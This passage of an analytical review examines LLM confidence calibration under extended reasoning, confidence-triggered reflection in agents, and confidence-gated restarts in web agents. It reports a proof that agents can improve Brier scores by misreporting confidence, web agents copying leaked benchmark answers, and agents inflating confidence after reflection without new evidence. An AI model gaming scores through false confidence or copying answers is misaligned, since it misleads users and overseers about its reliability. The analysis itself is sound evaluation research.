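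Mei and colleagues also isolated the questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

Testing for entrenchment also requires the change in confidence on questions the models always got right, which the researchers do not report. If confidence on those questions also rose by 7 points, the extra reasoning only made o3-mini more confident in everything. If it rose by 15, the extra reasoning made confidence a better indicator of which answers were right, even though it also raised confidence in wrong answers.

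Other evidence that long reasoning harms calibration is weaker or more specific. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets worsened overconfidence. It reports that accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high, so the models failed to lower their confidence as they made more mistakes. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), a small study, set its reasoning budgets through prompt wording, for example by asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the answer. Different wording can change stated confidence by itself, so the study can't show whether the extra reasoning harmed calibration.

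The length of a reasoning trace may affect confidence less than its content. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between changes in trace length and changes in confidence. When the researchers suppressed certain phrases and made the traces much shorter, average confidence for traces of a given length barely changed.

The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. In image experiments by Welch and colleagues, reasoning worsened the ECE of token probabilities in most settings, but improved the ECE of agreement between samples in all 16 settings where they could make the comparison.

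### Questions with many right answers

Work on tasks with several solutions provides evidence in favor of long reasoning. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every valid answer to a problem, such as every conflict-free course timetable. They compared the models' stated confidence with recall, the share of all valid answers that the model found.

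On timetables, the three models that reasoned briefly were extremely overconfident, with ECE above 78%. Models with long traces did better. OpenAI's o4-mini had an ECE below 10%, while the two open-weight models stayed above 56%. Guan and colleagues also paused long traces after a set number of reflections and recorded the answer and confidence at that point. More reflections raised recall and lowered confidence, nearly the opposite of entrenchment.

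Part of this may be specific to listing tasks. Each new solution a model finds is evidence that it had missed some, so searching further naturally reduces its confidence that the list is complete. A model that repeats a calculation and gets 1931 again has no similar reason to become less confident.

The score is also odd because it counts a model that finds nine of ten timetables and reports 90% confidence as perfectly calibrated, although its list is incomplete. Two of the three comparisons used different models for short and long reasoning (GPT-4o mini against o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3 against R1). The third used Qwen3-8B in both modes, but it found only about 10% of the timetables even in thinking mode.

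### Asking a model to review a finished trace

Mei and colleagues also tested a setup close to an ordinary revision loop. They gave a finished trace and answer to the same model in a new session, described them as another model's work, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Because the model could not change the answer, this step could affect confidence but not accuracy.

A neutral request for review slightly raised average expected calibration error (ECE) over the three hardest question sets. A request to find flaws lowered it on average, with most of the improvement on SimpleQA. In one example, o3-mini gave 95% confidence to a wrong chemistry answer. Its confidence was still 95% after the neutral review but fell to 75% after the search for flaws.

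By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration got worse under review, and the share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. On the same chemistry question, it started with 90% confidence in a different wrong answer. When prompted to identify the flaws, it found no significant ones and raised its confidence to 95%.

The label "another model" removed the bias towards a model's own answer in the latitude experiment, but it did not protect Claude here. A well-argued trace can persuade a reviewer no matter who wrote it. The researchers did not report AUROC, so the lower ECE in o3-mini may reflect only more caution about every answer, as with moving an answer into the user's message.

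### Evidence from 2026

Most of the reasoning models in these experiments came out in late 2024 or 2025, and results on the strongest current ones are scarce. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) again found that stated confidence tracks correctness more closely in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. The reasoning models also used a finer scale, with only 61.1% of their ratings being multiples of five, compared with 91.4% for the chat models. But confidence did not fall enough as questions got harder, so overconfidence grew with difficulty.

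*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) still treated reasoning models' tendency to state too much confidence as an open problem, and traced part of it to training. If a model starts out using only a narrow range of confidence values, it rarely tries others during reinforcement learning, so training has little chance to reward them. The proposed remedy teaches the model to use a wide range before reinforcement learning, with confidence targets based on its own repeated attempts at each question. On 16 benchmarks, this improved calibration and how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

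## An agent that reflects when its stated confidence is low

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research described an agent whose harness starts reflection each time the model's stated confidence falls below a threshold. In a long reasoning trace, reflection instead starts whenever the model happens to write a phrase like "Wait". The researchers measured both task success and calibration with reflection on and off, which few studies of agents do.

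### One step of the agent

With each action, the model states its confidence and explains its doubts, including what information might be missing. If the confidence is below a threshold, the harness holds back the action and sends the model a prompt to reflect. The prompt contains the context, the earlier response and the stated doubts, along with a request for a new response that addresses those doubts. The thresholds ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, with a default of 0.85.

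The harness collects three new candidates, sampled with some randomness so that they can differ. Each candidate may go through up to three rounds of revision while its confidence stays below the threshold. The harness then scores every proposed action *a* by

*S*(*a*) = (1 / *N*) × Σ *c*ₖ, summed over the candidates that propose *a*,

where *N* is the number of candidates and *c*ₖ is the confidence of candidate *k*. An action scores well if several candidates propose it and state high confidence in it.

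Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a shelf and the threshold is 0.85. The agent proposes opening a cabinet, with 0.70 confidence, because it may have looked there already. On reflection, two candidates propose going to the sink, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, and the third proposes opening a drawer, with 0.95. The scores are

*S*(sink) = (0.90 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.57 and *S*(drawer) = 0.95 / 3 = 0.32.

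The sink has the highest score, 0.57, although the drawer had the highest single confidence. This score is still below the threshold. If the prompt contained only the last five steps, as in some of the experiments, the harness loads the full history and runs the reflection once more. If all three candidates then name the sink, with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95, its score is 0.90 and the agent goes there.

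Under the rule in the main text, if one of three candidates differs from the others, the score is at most 0.67, so at these thresholds any disagreement makes the harness load the full history. An appendix instead applies the threshold to the candidate's own confidence, which would load the history less often.

After each step, the harness stores the observation, action, confidence and explanation for use in later prompts. The stored confidence is the winning candidate's own, not the score. If the first vote in the example had stood, the memory would show the trip to the sink with a confidence of 0.80 or 0.90 and no record of the disagreement that produced the score of 0.57.

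In one published run, the task was to examine a bowl with a desk lamp. The bowl was on the desk, but the lamp was elsewhere. An agent without reflection spent all 50 permitted steps looking around the desk and moving the bowl, and its confidence at the last step was 0.85. The Salesforce agent was about to look around the desk again, with 0.80 confidence, when it mentioned the missing lamp in its explanation. Its three candidates were all different actions, and it went to search a shelf. The winning candidate's score can't have been above 0.28, but the recorded confidence was 0.85. The agent finished the task in ten actions.

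### Calibration for a whole run

A run has one outcome but many confidence figures, so Zhang and colleagues reduce the figures to one before they compute ECE or the Brier score. They use the last figure, the lowest or the average. For a run with confidences of 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, the last is 0.90, the lowest is 0.60 and the average is 0.80.

The choice matters because some of these summaries can reward false reports. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) prove that an agent can improve the Brier score of its average or lowest confidence by misreporting its chances of success. Suppose a shopping task succeeds only if the shop stocks an item, which is true half the time, and the agent finds out at its second step. An honest agent reports 0.5 and then either 1 or 0. Its lowest confidence is 0.5 in successful runs and 0 in failed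 ones, for a Brier score of 0.125. An agent that falsely reported 1 at the first step and was honest at the second would score 0, the best possible score. Using only the last confidence avoids this problem but ignores the agent's earlier reports.

It is also unclear what the Salesforce agent's confidence refers to. The agent is prompted to give "your confidence level" after the action, but the prompt doesn't specify whether this means confidence in the action or in the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence can be calibrated for steps but not for runs. If each of ten steps is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 60% when errors are independent. It could be as high as 95% if errors always occur in the same runs, or as low as 50% if no run has more than one. In all three cases, a confidence of 95%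 would be accurate for every step, but it could be up to 45 percentage points too high for the run.

### Results on household and shopping tasks

The two main tests used 140 household tasks from ALFWorld and 140 shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million products. The baseline was ReAct, the standard loop in which an agent reasons, acts and reads the result.

| | Success | ECE, last confidence | ECE, lowest | ECE, average | Brier score, last |
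|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** | | | | | |
| ReAct | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.258 |
| Doubts kept in memory | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.160 | 0.220 |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 0.131 | 0.207 | 0.202 |
| Both | 74.3% | 0.174 | 0.093 | 0.162 | 0.218 |
| **WebShop** | | | | | |
| ReAct | 29.3% | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.342 | 0.288 |
| Doubts kept in memory | 31.4% | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.221 | 0.245 |
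| Reflection only | 38.6% | 0.209 | 0.262 | 0.242 | 0.231 |
| Both | 42.9% | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.215 | 0.242 |

The text gives the final WebShop success rate as 42.5%, but the correct figure is probably 42.9%, which equals 60 of 140 tasks and matches the reported gain of 13.6 points.

Reflection accounts for most of the extra successes. The agent solved three more household tasks than ReAct when it only kept its doubts in memory, and fifteen more when it also reflected. Extra sampling alone does not seem to explain this. A baseline that sampled six responses at every step and took the most common action reached 69.5% on ALFWorld and 37.1% on WebShop. Reflexion, which retries after failed attempts, reached 67.9% and 30.7%.

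Calibration improved mainly when the agent kept its doubts in memory. On ALFWorld, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) at the end of the run from 0.306 to 0.109, but adding reflection raised it to 0.174. If all three agents were overconfident at every confidence level, their average final confidence was about 94% without stored doubts, 77% with them, and 92% with reflection added. Reflection would then have raised final confidence by about 15 percentage points and success by about 9. The published confidence curves fit this estimate, because they are lower when the agent only stores its doubts and higher again when it also reflects.

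One likely reason is that reflection changes the agent's memory. Later prompts then include the new explanation, in which the model is asked to say how it addressed its concerns, instead of sentences such as "I do not see the desklamp". Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly.

When reflection was added to the stored doubts, ECE rose clearly in two of six comparisons (three on each set of tasks), from 0.109 to 0.174 for the last confidence on ALFWorld and from 0.138 to 0.210 for the lowest confidence on WebShop. In the other four, it changed by 0.011 or less, including an improvement from 0.104 to 0.093 for the lowest confidence on ALFWorld. With 140 tasks, changes that small are probably noise.

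The Brier scores are less favorable than the ECE. On ALFWorld, the full agent's final confidence scored 0.218, worse than the 0.191 it would have scored by reporting its overall success rate, 74.3%, after every run. The agent could not have known that rate in advance, but the comparison shows how far off its confidence was. Its AUROC, however, was excellent at 0.968. Most successful runs must have ended with slightly higher confidence than most failed ones, with both near the top of the scale. Using past runs to recalibrate the agent's confidence could therefore correct much of the error.

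Zhang and colleagues also added the method to a system that writes research reports, where the model rated its search plan before running any searches. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as both the model and the judge, the overall score rose from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100. The reports had no right or wrong outcome to check the model's confidence against.

### Thresholds and cost

A higher threshold makes the agent reflect more often. In a separate set of runs, apparently on ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold and the amount of history in the prompt. The last three columns are for the runs with full history.

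| Threshold | Success, last five steps only | Success, full history | Steps with reflection | Reflections that raised confidence | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 72.9% | 87.1% | 35.2% | 95.0% | 0.737, 0.833 |
| 0.85 | 82.9% | 87.9% | 35.5% | 95.7% | 0.741, 0.835 |
| 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.1% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 0.807, 0.875 |
| 0.95 | 88.6% | 90.0% | 82.8% | 91.5% | 0.815, 0.882 |

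Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 more than doubled the share of steps on which the agent reflected. About two-fifths of the steps must have had a stated confidence in that range. Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.90 as the best trade-off. They describe the agent as reflecting "only when necessary", but at that setting it reflects on more than three-quarters of its steps.

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 let the agent solve seven more tasks with the full history in its prompt, and twenty more with only the last five steps. The gain was probably larger in the five-step setting because reflection can load the full history there, so the agent recovers facts it had lost. Recovering those facts is closer to looking up evidence than to reconsidering an answer.

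Reflection also adds computation to each run. The number of extra model calls rose from 1,013 at a threshold of 0.80 to 2,097 at 0.90. Shorter runs offset part of this. On tasks that both agents solved, the Salesforce agent averaged 13.7 steps and ReAct averaged 16.2. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the agent uses about 1.4 times as many tokens per task on ALFWorld, but argue that it still uses fewer per solved task. Their success rates do not support this. An increase from 63.6% to 74.3% means 1.17 times as many solved tasks, so the number of tokens per solved task would rise by about 20%.

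### Confidence gains in failed runs

Zhang and colleagues plotted the confidence of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 before and after reflection, and found that it often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones. They call the worst cases "Delusional Confirmation". In these, the model starts with low confidence (0.5, for example), writes a plausible but wrong justification, and adopts the resulting plan with high confidence (0.9).

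A rise in confidence after reflection would be entrenchment, because the agent reflects before it acts and has no new observations unless the harness loads more history. In one of the research reports, confidence in the search plan rose from 0.88 to 0.96 before the agent had run any searches. Some of that rise may have been justified, because the new plan covered nine subtopics instead of four.

Zhang and colleagues argue that confidence rises more in failed runs partly because successful runs often start above 0.90 and have little room to increase. But a step that starts above 0.90 triggers reflection only at the 0.95 threshold, so this ceiling cannot explain the pattern at lower thresholds.

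They also reply that the agent fixed 14.3% of ReAct's failures and lost only 3.6% of its successes, but these percentages are of all 140 tasks. The agent solved 20 of the 51 tasks that ReAct failed (39%) and failed 5 of the 89 that ReAct solved (6%). It therefore fixed failures at seven times the rate it lost successes, and given ReAct's success rate, it needed a ratio of only 1.75 to break even. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur in about 0.4% of tests, so the improvement in success is convincing.

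One of the lost tasks shows how reflection can do harm. The agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly below the threshold. During reflection it considered whether the pen was a pencil, went to look in a drawer, and ran out of steps.

Even with the higher success rate, the Salesforce agent may still be overconfident when it fails. Both agents failed on 31 tasks, and a user needs to know how confident the Salesforce agent was at the end of those. If reflection helps the agent solve more tasks but leaves its confidence at 0.90 on the ones it fails, the user gets less warning of the remaining failures.

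### Regression to the mean

With full history, confidence rose in more than nine of every ten reflections. Some rise is expected because the harness selects only low scores, which tend to rise when measured again. If the agent had reflected on a random sample of steps, such a predictable rise would suggest a bad first estimate or a biased review.

Stated confidence contains some random variation. The same prompt might produce 0.75 on one occasion and 0.85 on another. A threshold catches more of the unluckily low readings, and a second reading would be higher on average even if the model had reconsidered nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the simplest case, the expected second reading is

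μ + ρ × (*c* − μ),

where *c* is the first reading, μ is the average over all steps and ρ is the correlation between two readings of the same step.

Suppose the average is 0.85 and the correlation is 0.5. Steps that start at 0.74 would then rise by 5.5 points on average, to 0.795. The observed rise at the 0.80 threshold with full history was 9.6 points, so with these invented values, asking again would account for more than half of that rise.

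Regression to the mean can also produce larger gains in confidence in failed runs. If the selected steps in failed runs start at 0.65, they would rise by 10 points, while steps in successful runs that start at 0.80 would rise by only 2.5. If confidence is informative, failed runs should have lower average confidence than successful runs. With an average of 0.75, the expected rise in failed runs would be 5 points, still twice the rise in successful runs. The larger rise in failed runs is therefore weak evidence of delusion by itself.

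The design also pushes stated confidence upward in other ways. A candidate stops revising once its confidence reaches the threshold, so a reading that is high by chance ends the process. If chance alone gave each round a 30% probability of reaching the threshold, 66% of candidates would reach it within three rounds. The vote also favors actions with high stated confidence, and asking the model how it addressed its concerns implies that it did.

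A proper control would repeat the original prompt, instead of the reflection prompt, for a random half of the steps below the threshold. Everything else would stay the same, including the three candidates, the stopping rule and the vote. The rise in confidence in this group would measure the effect of selection and repeated sampling, and any further rise in the other half would come from reflection. Running both groups to the end would show whether that further rise was larger in runs that failed. It would also help to reflect on some high-confidence steps, where regression to the mean predicts a fall in confidence. Zhang and colleagues ran no such control, so their data cannot separate delusion from remeasurement.

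### Whether low confidence picks the right step

The agent also relies on its stated confidence to identify the steps that need reflection. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long web-research tasks with five open-weight models. Stated confidence separated correct runs from incorrect ones well at the last step, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but the AUROC was only about 0.60 halfway through. Of the runs that a confidence threshold of 0.80 flagged at the halfway point, 68% later failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so the threshold was little better than flagging runs at random.

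They attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, the agent switched to a new approach at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times on average. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is a poor guide to its final answer. The agent was severely overconfident both halfway through and at the end, although ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.34.

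Without triggered reflection, final confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in correct runs and 6 points below it in incorrect ones, the opposite of Delusional Confirmation. These agents read new search results between ratings, whereas the Salesforce agent rates a new proposal before acting, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the contrast fits the view that new evidence does more than reconsideration to make confidence informative.

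Li, Yu and colleagues also reproduced the Salesforce agent with two models. For a similar number of steps, restarting the task when final confidence was low gave higher accuracy than reflecting along the way. This may not hold for household tasks, where an agent's actions change its surroundings. On command-line tasks, where actions also change the surroundings, the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78.

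Stated confidence can also stay level when a run is making no progress, as in the bowl example. On WebShop, Raghu and colleagues compared 163 completed runs of Gemma 4 31B with 145 that hit the step limit. The runs that hit the limit were three times as long, but average confidence differed by only 0.007.

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of where to intervene. They took 1,864 runs by two open-weight models, tried each of four interventions separately at every step before the last, and let the agent finish each time. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, including those for steps that no threshold would have selected.

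Measures of uncertainty identified failing runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. They were much worse at identifying the step where intervening would help. Within a failed run, the best measure had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of intervening. Intervening in a successful run could also do harm. On AppWorld, whose tasks involve operating simulated apps through code, intervening at a random step of such a run lowered the average score by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen.

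They then tried the Salesforce trigger without its memory or its vote, normally with at most one intervention per run:

| Task and model | No intervention | Salesforce trigger | Intervention in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 74.9 | 76.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 61.4 | 63.9 |

The trigger's only large gain was for Qwen on ALFWorld, and intervening in every run did slightly better there. On AppWorld, the trigger changed scores by less than half a point. Choosing when to intervene therefore added little or nothing in these tests. The results do not show that the full Salesforce agent is ineffective, because that agent can reflect many times per run and also keeps its stated doubts in memory. Li, Duan and colleagues suspect that this memory works by making the agent think further at each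 step, because the agent wrote twice as much text with it in their runs.

Gemma also stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, so a threshold on stated confidence can't distinguish between most of them. The researchers trained a monitor on the measured outcomes, using 14 measures based on token probabilities, and it improved scores by 7.8 points on average. In one analysis, they subtracted the change that comes from rerunning the agent from the same step, and the monitor still did best in 10 of 12 settings. This subtraction controls for the effect of repeated sampling on success, while the Salesforce experiments have no such control for its effect on confidence.

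### Reflecting in the middle of a solution

Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, apply a similar trigger inside a single reasoning trace. Their method, published in December 2025, does not ask the model for its confidence. It uses the probabilities of the *k* most likely next tokens,

token confidence = −(1 / *k*) × Σ log *p*ⱼ,

and averages the result over a sliding window of recent tokens. With *k* = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, while an even split gives 0.69, so a higher value means a clearer preference. The published formula lacks the minus sign and would rank these two the other way round, which is presumably a misprint.

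To set the threshold, the software generates some complete warm-up traces, records the lowest window average in each, and takes the 10th percentile of those values. When a later trace's window average falls below the threshold, the software pauses the trace and gives the model the problem and its partial solution, with instructions to find and correct any error. The software then appends the correction to the partial solution and lets the model continue.

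Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, using 16 warm-up traces and 16 more for each problem. Their comparisons included DeepConf, an earlier method that abandons low-confidence traces.

| Response to low confidence | Accuracy | Interrupted traces that ended right | Tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain vote among traces | 70.0% | – | 16.7 |
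| Abandon the trace (DeepConf) | 73.3% | – | 15.6 |
| Rewrite from the last sentence | 76.7% | 35.4% | 16.5 |
| Reflect and continue | 83.3% | 65.8% | 18.0 |

The rewriting condition separates the effect of reflection from the effect of trying again. With rewriting alone, more than a third of the interrupted traces ended with the right answer, and reflection nearly doubled that share. But rewriting one sentence leaves any earlier mistake in place, so restarting from an earlier point would be a stricter comparison. The study does not report how many of these traces would have reached the right answer without an interruption.

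Reflecting and rewriting differ in accuracy by only two problems out of thirty, and part of that difference may be due to chance in the vote. If the later traces resemble the warm-up traces, only about two of the 16 traces for each problem should fall below the threshold, and altering two traces can change a majority vote only when the vote is close.

Zeng and colleagues did not measure calibration. Token probabilities may well recover after a correction, but a fluent wrong correction could also make the text after it more predictable. A return to high confidence would therefore not show that the model had fixed its mistake.

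## A web agent that starts over when its confidence is low

An agent with low confidence in its answer can start over instead of reviewing its work. Li, Yu and colleagues found that agents on long web-research tasks were more accurate when they restarted than when they reflected. BrowseConf, which Ou and colleagues at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab described in October 2025, makes up to ten attempts, stopping when an answer's stated confidence reaches a threshold. If no answer reaches it, BrowseConf returns the one with the highest confidence.

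In one published run, the agent had to use clues about a director to name their short film about a bullied high schooler. After more than 70 steps, it answered "Dead Kids", a feature film, with 82% confidence. The harness rejected this answer and restarted the agent with no record of the attempt. The agent then found the right film, "Lipstick", in 18 steps, with 96% confidence.

### A good ranking on a bad scale

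Ou and colleagues first measured calibration on single attempts at BrowseComp, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the models stated 90% to 94% confidence, even the more accurate one, DeepSeek, was right only 53% of the time. Accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%. The stated confidence was far too high as a probability, but it ranked answers well by how likely they were to be correct.

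The instructions probably helped the ranking. They required the agent to assume that every question has an answer and never to reply that it couldn't find one, so an agent that had found nothing had to guess, and could give the guess a low confidence.

Leaked answers can also make confidence look more informative than it is. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, found that web agents sometimes retrieve benchmark answers, or other agents' solutions, from the open web. An agent that copies a leaked answer will usually be right and confident. If this happened in some BrowseConf runs, confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones less well on unpublished questions.

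### Choosing the threshold on other questions

Because the scale is so inflated, a developer can't set the threshold at 80% and expect 80% accuracy. Ou and colleagues chose it from data instead. They ran each model once on 500 questions from SailorFog-QA, a separate set of web-search questions, and took the lowest threshold τ that satisfied

(Acc(confidence ≥ τ) − Acc) / Acc ≥ *k* / 100,

where Acc is accuracy on all 500 questions and Acc(confidence ≥ τ) is accuracy on the answers that pass. If overall accuracy is 40% and *k* is 20, the answers that pass must be at least 48% right.

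This method chooses thresholds without using the test questions, but it guarantees only an improvement over the average accuracy on SailorFog-QA, not any particular accuracy on harder questions. The resulting thresholds were high enough that, in the published runs, the harness rejected answers with 92% confidence and accepted answers with 96%.

A strict threshold also rejects correct answers. For gpt-oss-120b with blank restarts, *k* = 10 gave higher accuracy than *k* = 20 at every limit below ten attempts. At the tenth attempt, accuracy with *k* = 20 jumped because the harness returned the most confident of the answers it had rejected.

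A confidence threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that wrong outputs from stronger models are more likely to pass a fixed check, and advises remeasuring the check's error rates whenever the generating model changes. This agent's confidence comes from the same model that generates its answers, so replacing the model changes both the answers and the check.

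### Three ways to start over

Ou and colleagues compared three versions of the loop. The simplest starts each attempt from a blank context. The second gives the agent a summary of the evidence it has gathered, unvisited pages that look promising, and the state of the search. The third lists the agent's earlier answers as "identified incorrect answers" and forbids repeating them unless they turn out to be correct.

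The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of attempts in brackets. BrowseComp-ZH is a similar set of 289 questions in Chinese.

| | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp-ZH | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8 | 38.0 | 29.5 | 51.1 |
| Majority vote of ten | 47.5 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 59.9 |
| Vote of ten weighted by confidence | 52.2 | 53.3 | 38.7 | 59.9 |
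| Blank restarts | 52.1 (3.76) | 51.6 (2.32) | 41.3 (5.67) | 59.2 (3.43) |
| Restarts with a summary | 48.7 (3.31) | 49.2 (2.06) | 40.1 (5.55) | 53.4 (3.74) |
| Restarts with earlier answers forbidden | 54.5 (3.87) | 54.0 (2.43) | 41.8 (5.72) | 54.3 (3.68) |
| At least one of ten attempts right | 70.3 | 74.7 | 68.6 | 82.0 |

On BrowseComp, blank restarts raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 18.3 points and beat a majority vote that used more than twice as many attempts. The bottom row shows the possible gain if a perfect judge picked the best answer from ten attempts. The loop achieved half of that gain for gpt-oss-120b and 30% of it for DeepSeek.

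Some of the improvement may not depend on the model's stated confidence. When an attempt fills the context window before producing an answer, the harness assigns it a confidence of −1 and retries. Any harness could detect these failures without a confidence score from the model, and Ou and colleagues don't report how many there were.

Comparing votes with and without confidence weighting gives cleaner evidence that stated confidence is useful, since both use ten attempts. Weighting by confidence added 4.7 points for gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp but nothing for DeepSeek on the Chinese questions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar gain for gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp, from 30.0% to 35.3%. But on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, the same weighting lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's Tongyi-DeepResearch from 79.6% to 73.8%.

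Telling the agent to avoid its earlier answers worked better than restarting it from scratch in three of the four settings. In the fourth, DeepSeek on the Chinese questions, it was 4.9 points worse. DeepSeek's first attempts in that setting were right 51% of the time, the highest rate in the table, so more of the answers it was told to avoid were probably correct.

### Starting blank or carrying notes

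In all four settings, restarting with a summary of the previous attempt scored lower than restarting from scratch, by 1.2 to 5.8 points. This fits the earlier finding that a model favors its own answer when that answer is visible. In one published run, the agent correctly answered that a college opened in 2004, with 92% confidence. After reading the summary, it began its next attempt by reasoning that the answer was "likely 2004", searched again, and returned 2004 with 97% confidence. Ou and colleagues warn that a summary could also make the agent overconfident in a wrong answer, but they did not test this.

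Summaries may also lower scores by shortening the search. DeepSeek took far fewer steps on its second attempt when it had a summary. However, forbidding earlier answers also shortened its searches, and accuracy on BrowseComp was then slightly higher than with blank restarts, so a shorter search is not enough to explain the lower scores. Researchers could isolate the effect of the earlier answer by comparing ordinary summaries with summaries that omit that answer and anything that reveals it.

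Five months later, the same lab published stronger evidence against summaries. *AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of continuing when an agent's context grows too long, regardless of the agent's confidence. The table covers BrowseComp questions on which every method had to intervene.

| Model | Questions | Blank restart: answers given | Of these, right | Summary: answers given | Of these, right |
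|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 122 | 51 | 35 | 68 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 40 | 24 | 72 | 22 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 45 | 11 | 9 | 35 | 9 |

Across the three models, agents with summaries gave 73 more answers than agents that restarted blank, but two fewer correct answers. A summary seems to help an agent finish without helping it find the right answer. Feng and colleagues did not record confidence, so the results don't show whether the agents were confident in the extra wrong answers.

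Starting blank also throws away useful evidence. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 was trying to identify a rapper and had just found a good lead after following several wrong ones. The summary kept the main wrong lead, and after a blank restart the agent went back to a broad search. Keeping only the last five steps preserved the new lead and led to the answer.

Other experiments don't show a consistent advantage for either approach. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, compared blank retries with Reflexion, which carries written lessons from one attempt to the next. With six attempts per task, Reflexion did better in four of six combinations of model and environment and worse in two. They also repeated the original Reflexion test on HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini. Blank retries raised its accuracy from 36% to 50% in five attempts, while retries with reflections reached 49%. Much of the apparent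 learning from failure may therefore come from having more attempts. As in the original test, retries ended only when the agent had truly succeeded.

Asking an agent to keep going seems to do very little. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied searches in which the agent gave up or returned a wrong answer that it openly doubted. On BrowseComp, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's searches ended this way. Prompting the agent up to twice to keep searching lowered this only to 57.8%. Removing old tool results from the context when it grew too long lowered it to 33.6% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 46.0%. This apparently left the agent's earlier reasoning in place, so the agent did not start from scratch. Summaries did better than removing tool results in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three.

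### How retrying changes the meaning of confidence

Restarting from scratch removes the earlier answer but not the effect of selecting answers by confidence. Suppose an agent faces 2,000 questions and can solve half of them. Each attempt at a solvable question is right 60% of the time, and every attempt at the others is wrong. Right answers pass the confidence threshold 70% of the time and wrong ones 20%, and all attempts are independent.

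On the first attempt, the agent gets 600 of the 1,000 solvable questions right, and 420 of those answers pass. Another 80 of the 400 wrong answers to solvable questions also pass, as do 200 of the 1,000 answers to unsolvable questions. The harness therefore accepts 700 answers, of which 60% are right, and retries the remaining questions.

| Attempt | Solvable questions left | Unsolvable questions left | Answers accepted | Right | Share right |
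|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 420 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 800 | 410 | 210 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 250 | 640 | 253 | 105 | 41.5% |

Each attempt removes half of the solvable questions but only a fifth of the unsolvable ones, so a growing share of the remaining questions are unsolvable. Only 3% of the answers accepted on the tenth attempt are right, even though the agent's judgment has not changed and it has seen none of its earlier work. An answer accepted on the third attempt is less likely to be right than one accepted on the first because the agent has already failed twice to reach a confident answer to that question.

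The loop still raises the share of all questions answered correctly, from 30% with one attempt to 42% with ten. But suppose the developer had programmed the harness to report 60% confidence for each accepted answer, based on the accuracy of passing answers on single attempts. Over ten attempts, only 44% of the accepted answers would be right, so the reported confidence would be 16 points too high.

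More attempts can't raise accuracy much above 42%. On a solvable question, 84% of accepted answers are right (420 of 500), however many attempts the agent needs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Repeated sampling doesn't make the tests better at catching wrong programs, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how many samples the model draws. If wrong answers do harm, it is often better to stop before ten attempts. In the invented example, attempts four to ten add 104 right answers and 424 wrong ones. An agent that stopped after three attempts and admitted failure on the rest would be right on 54% of the answers it gave.

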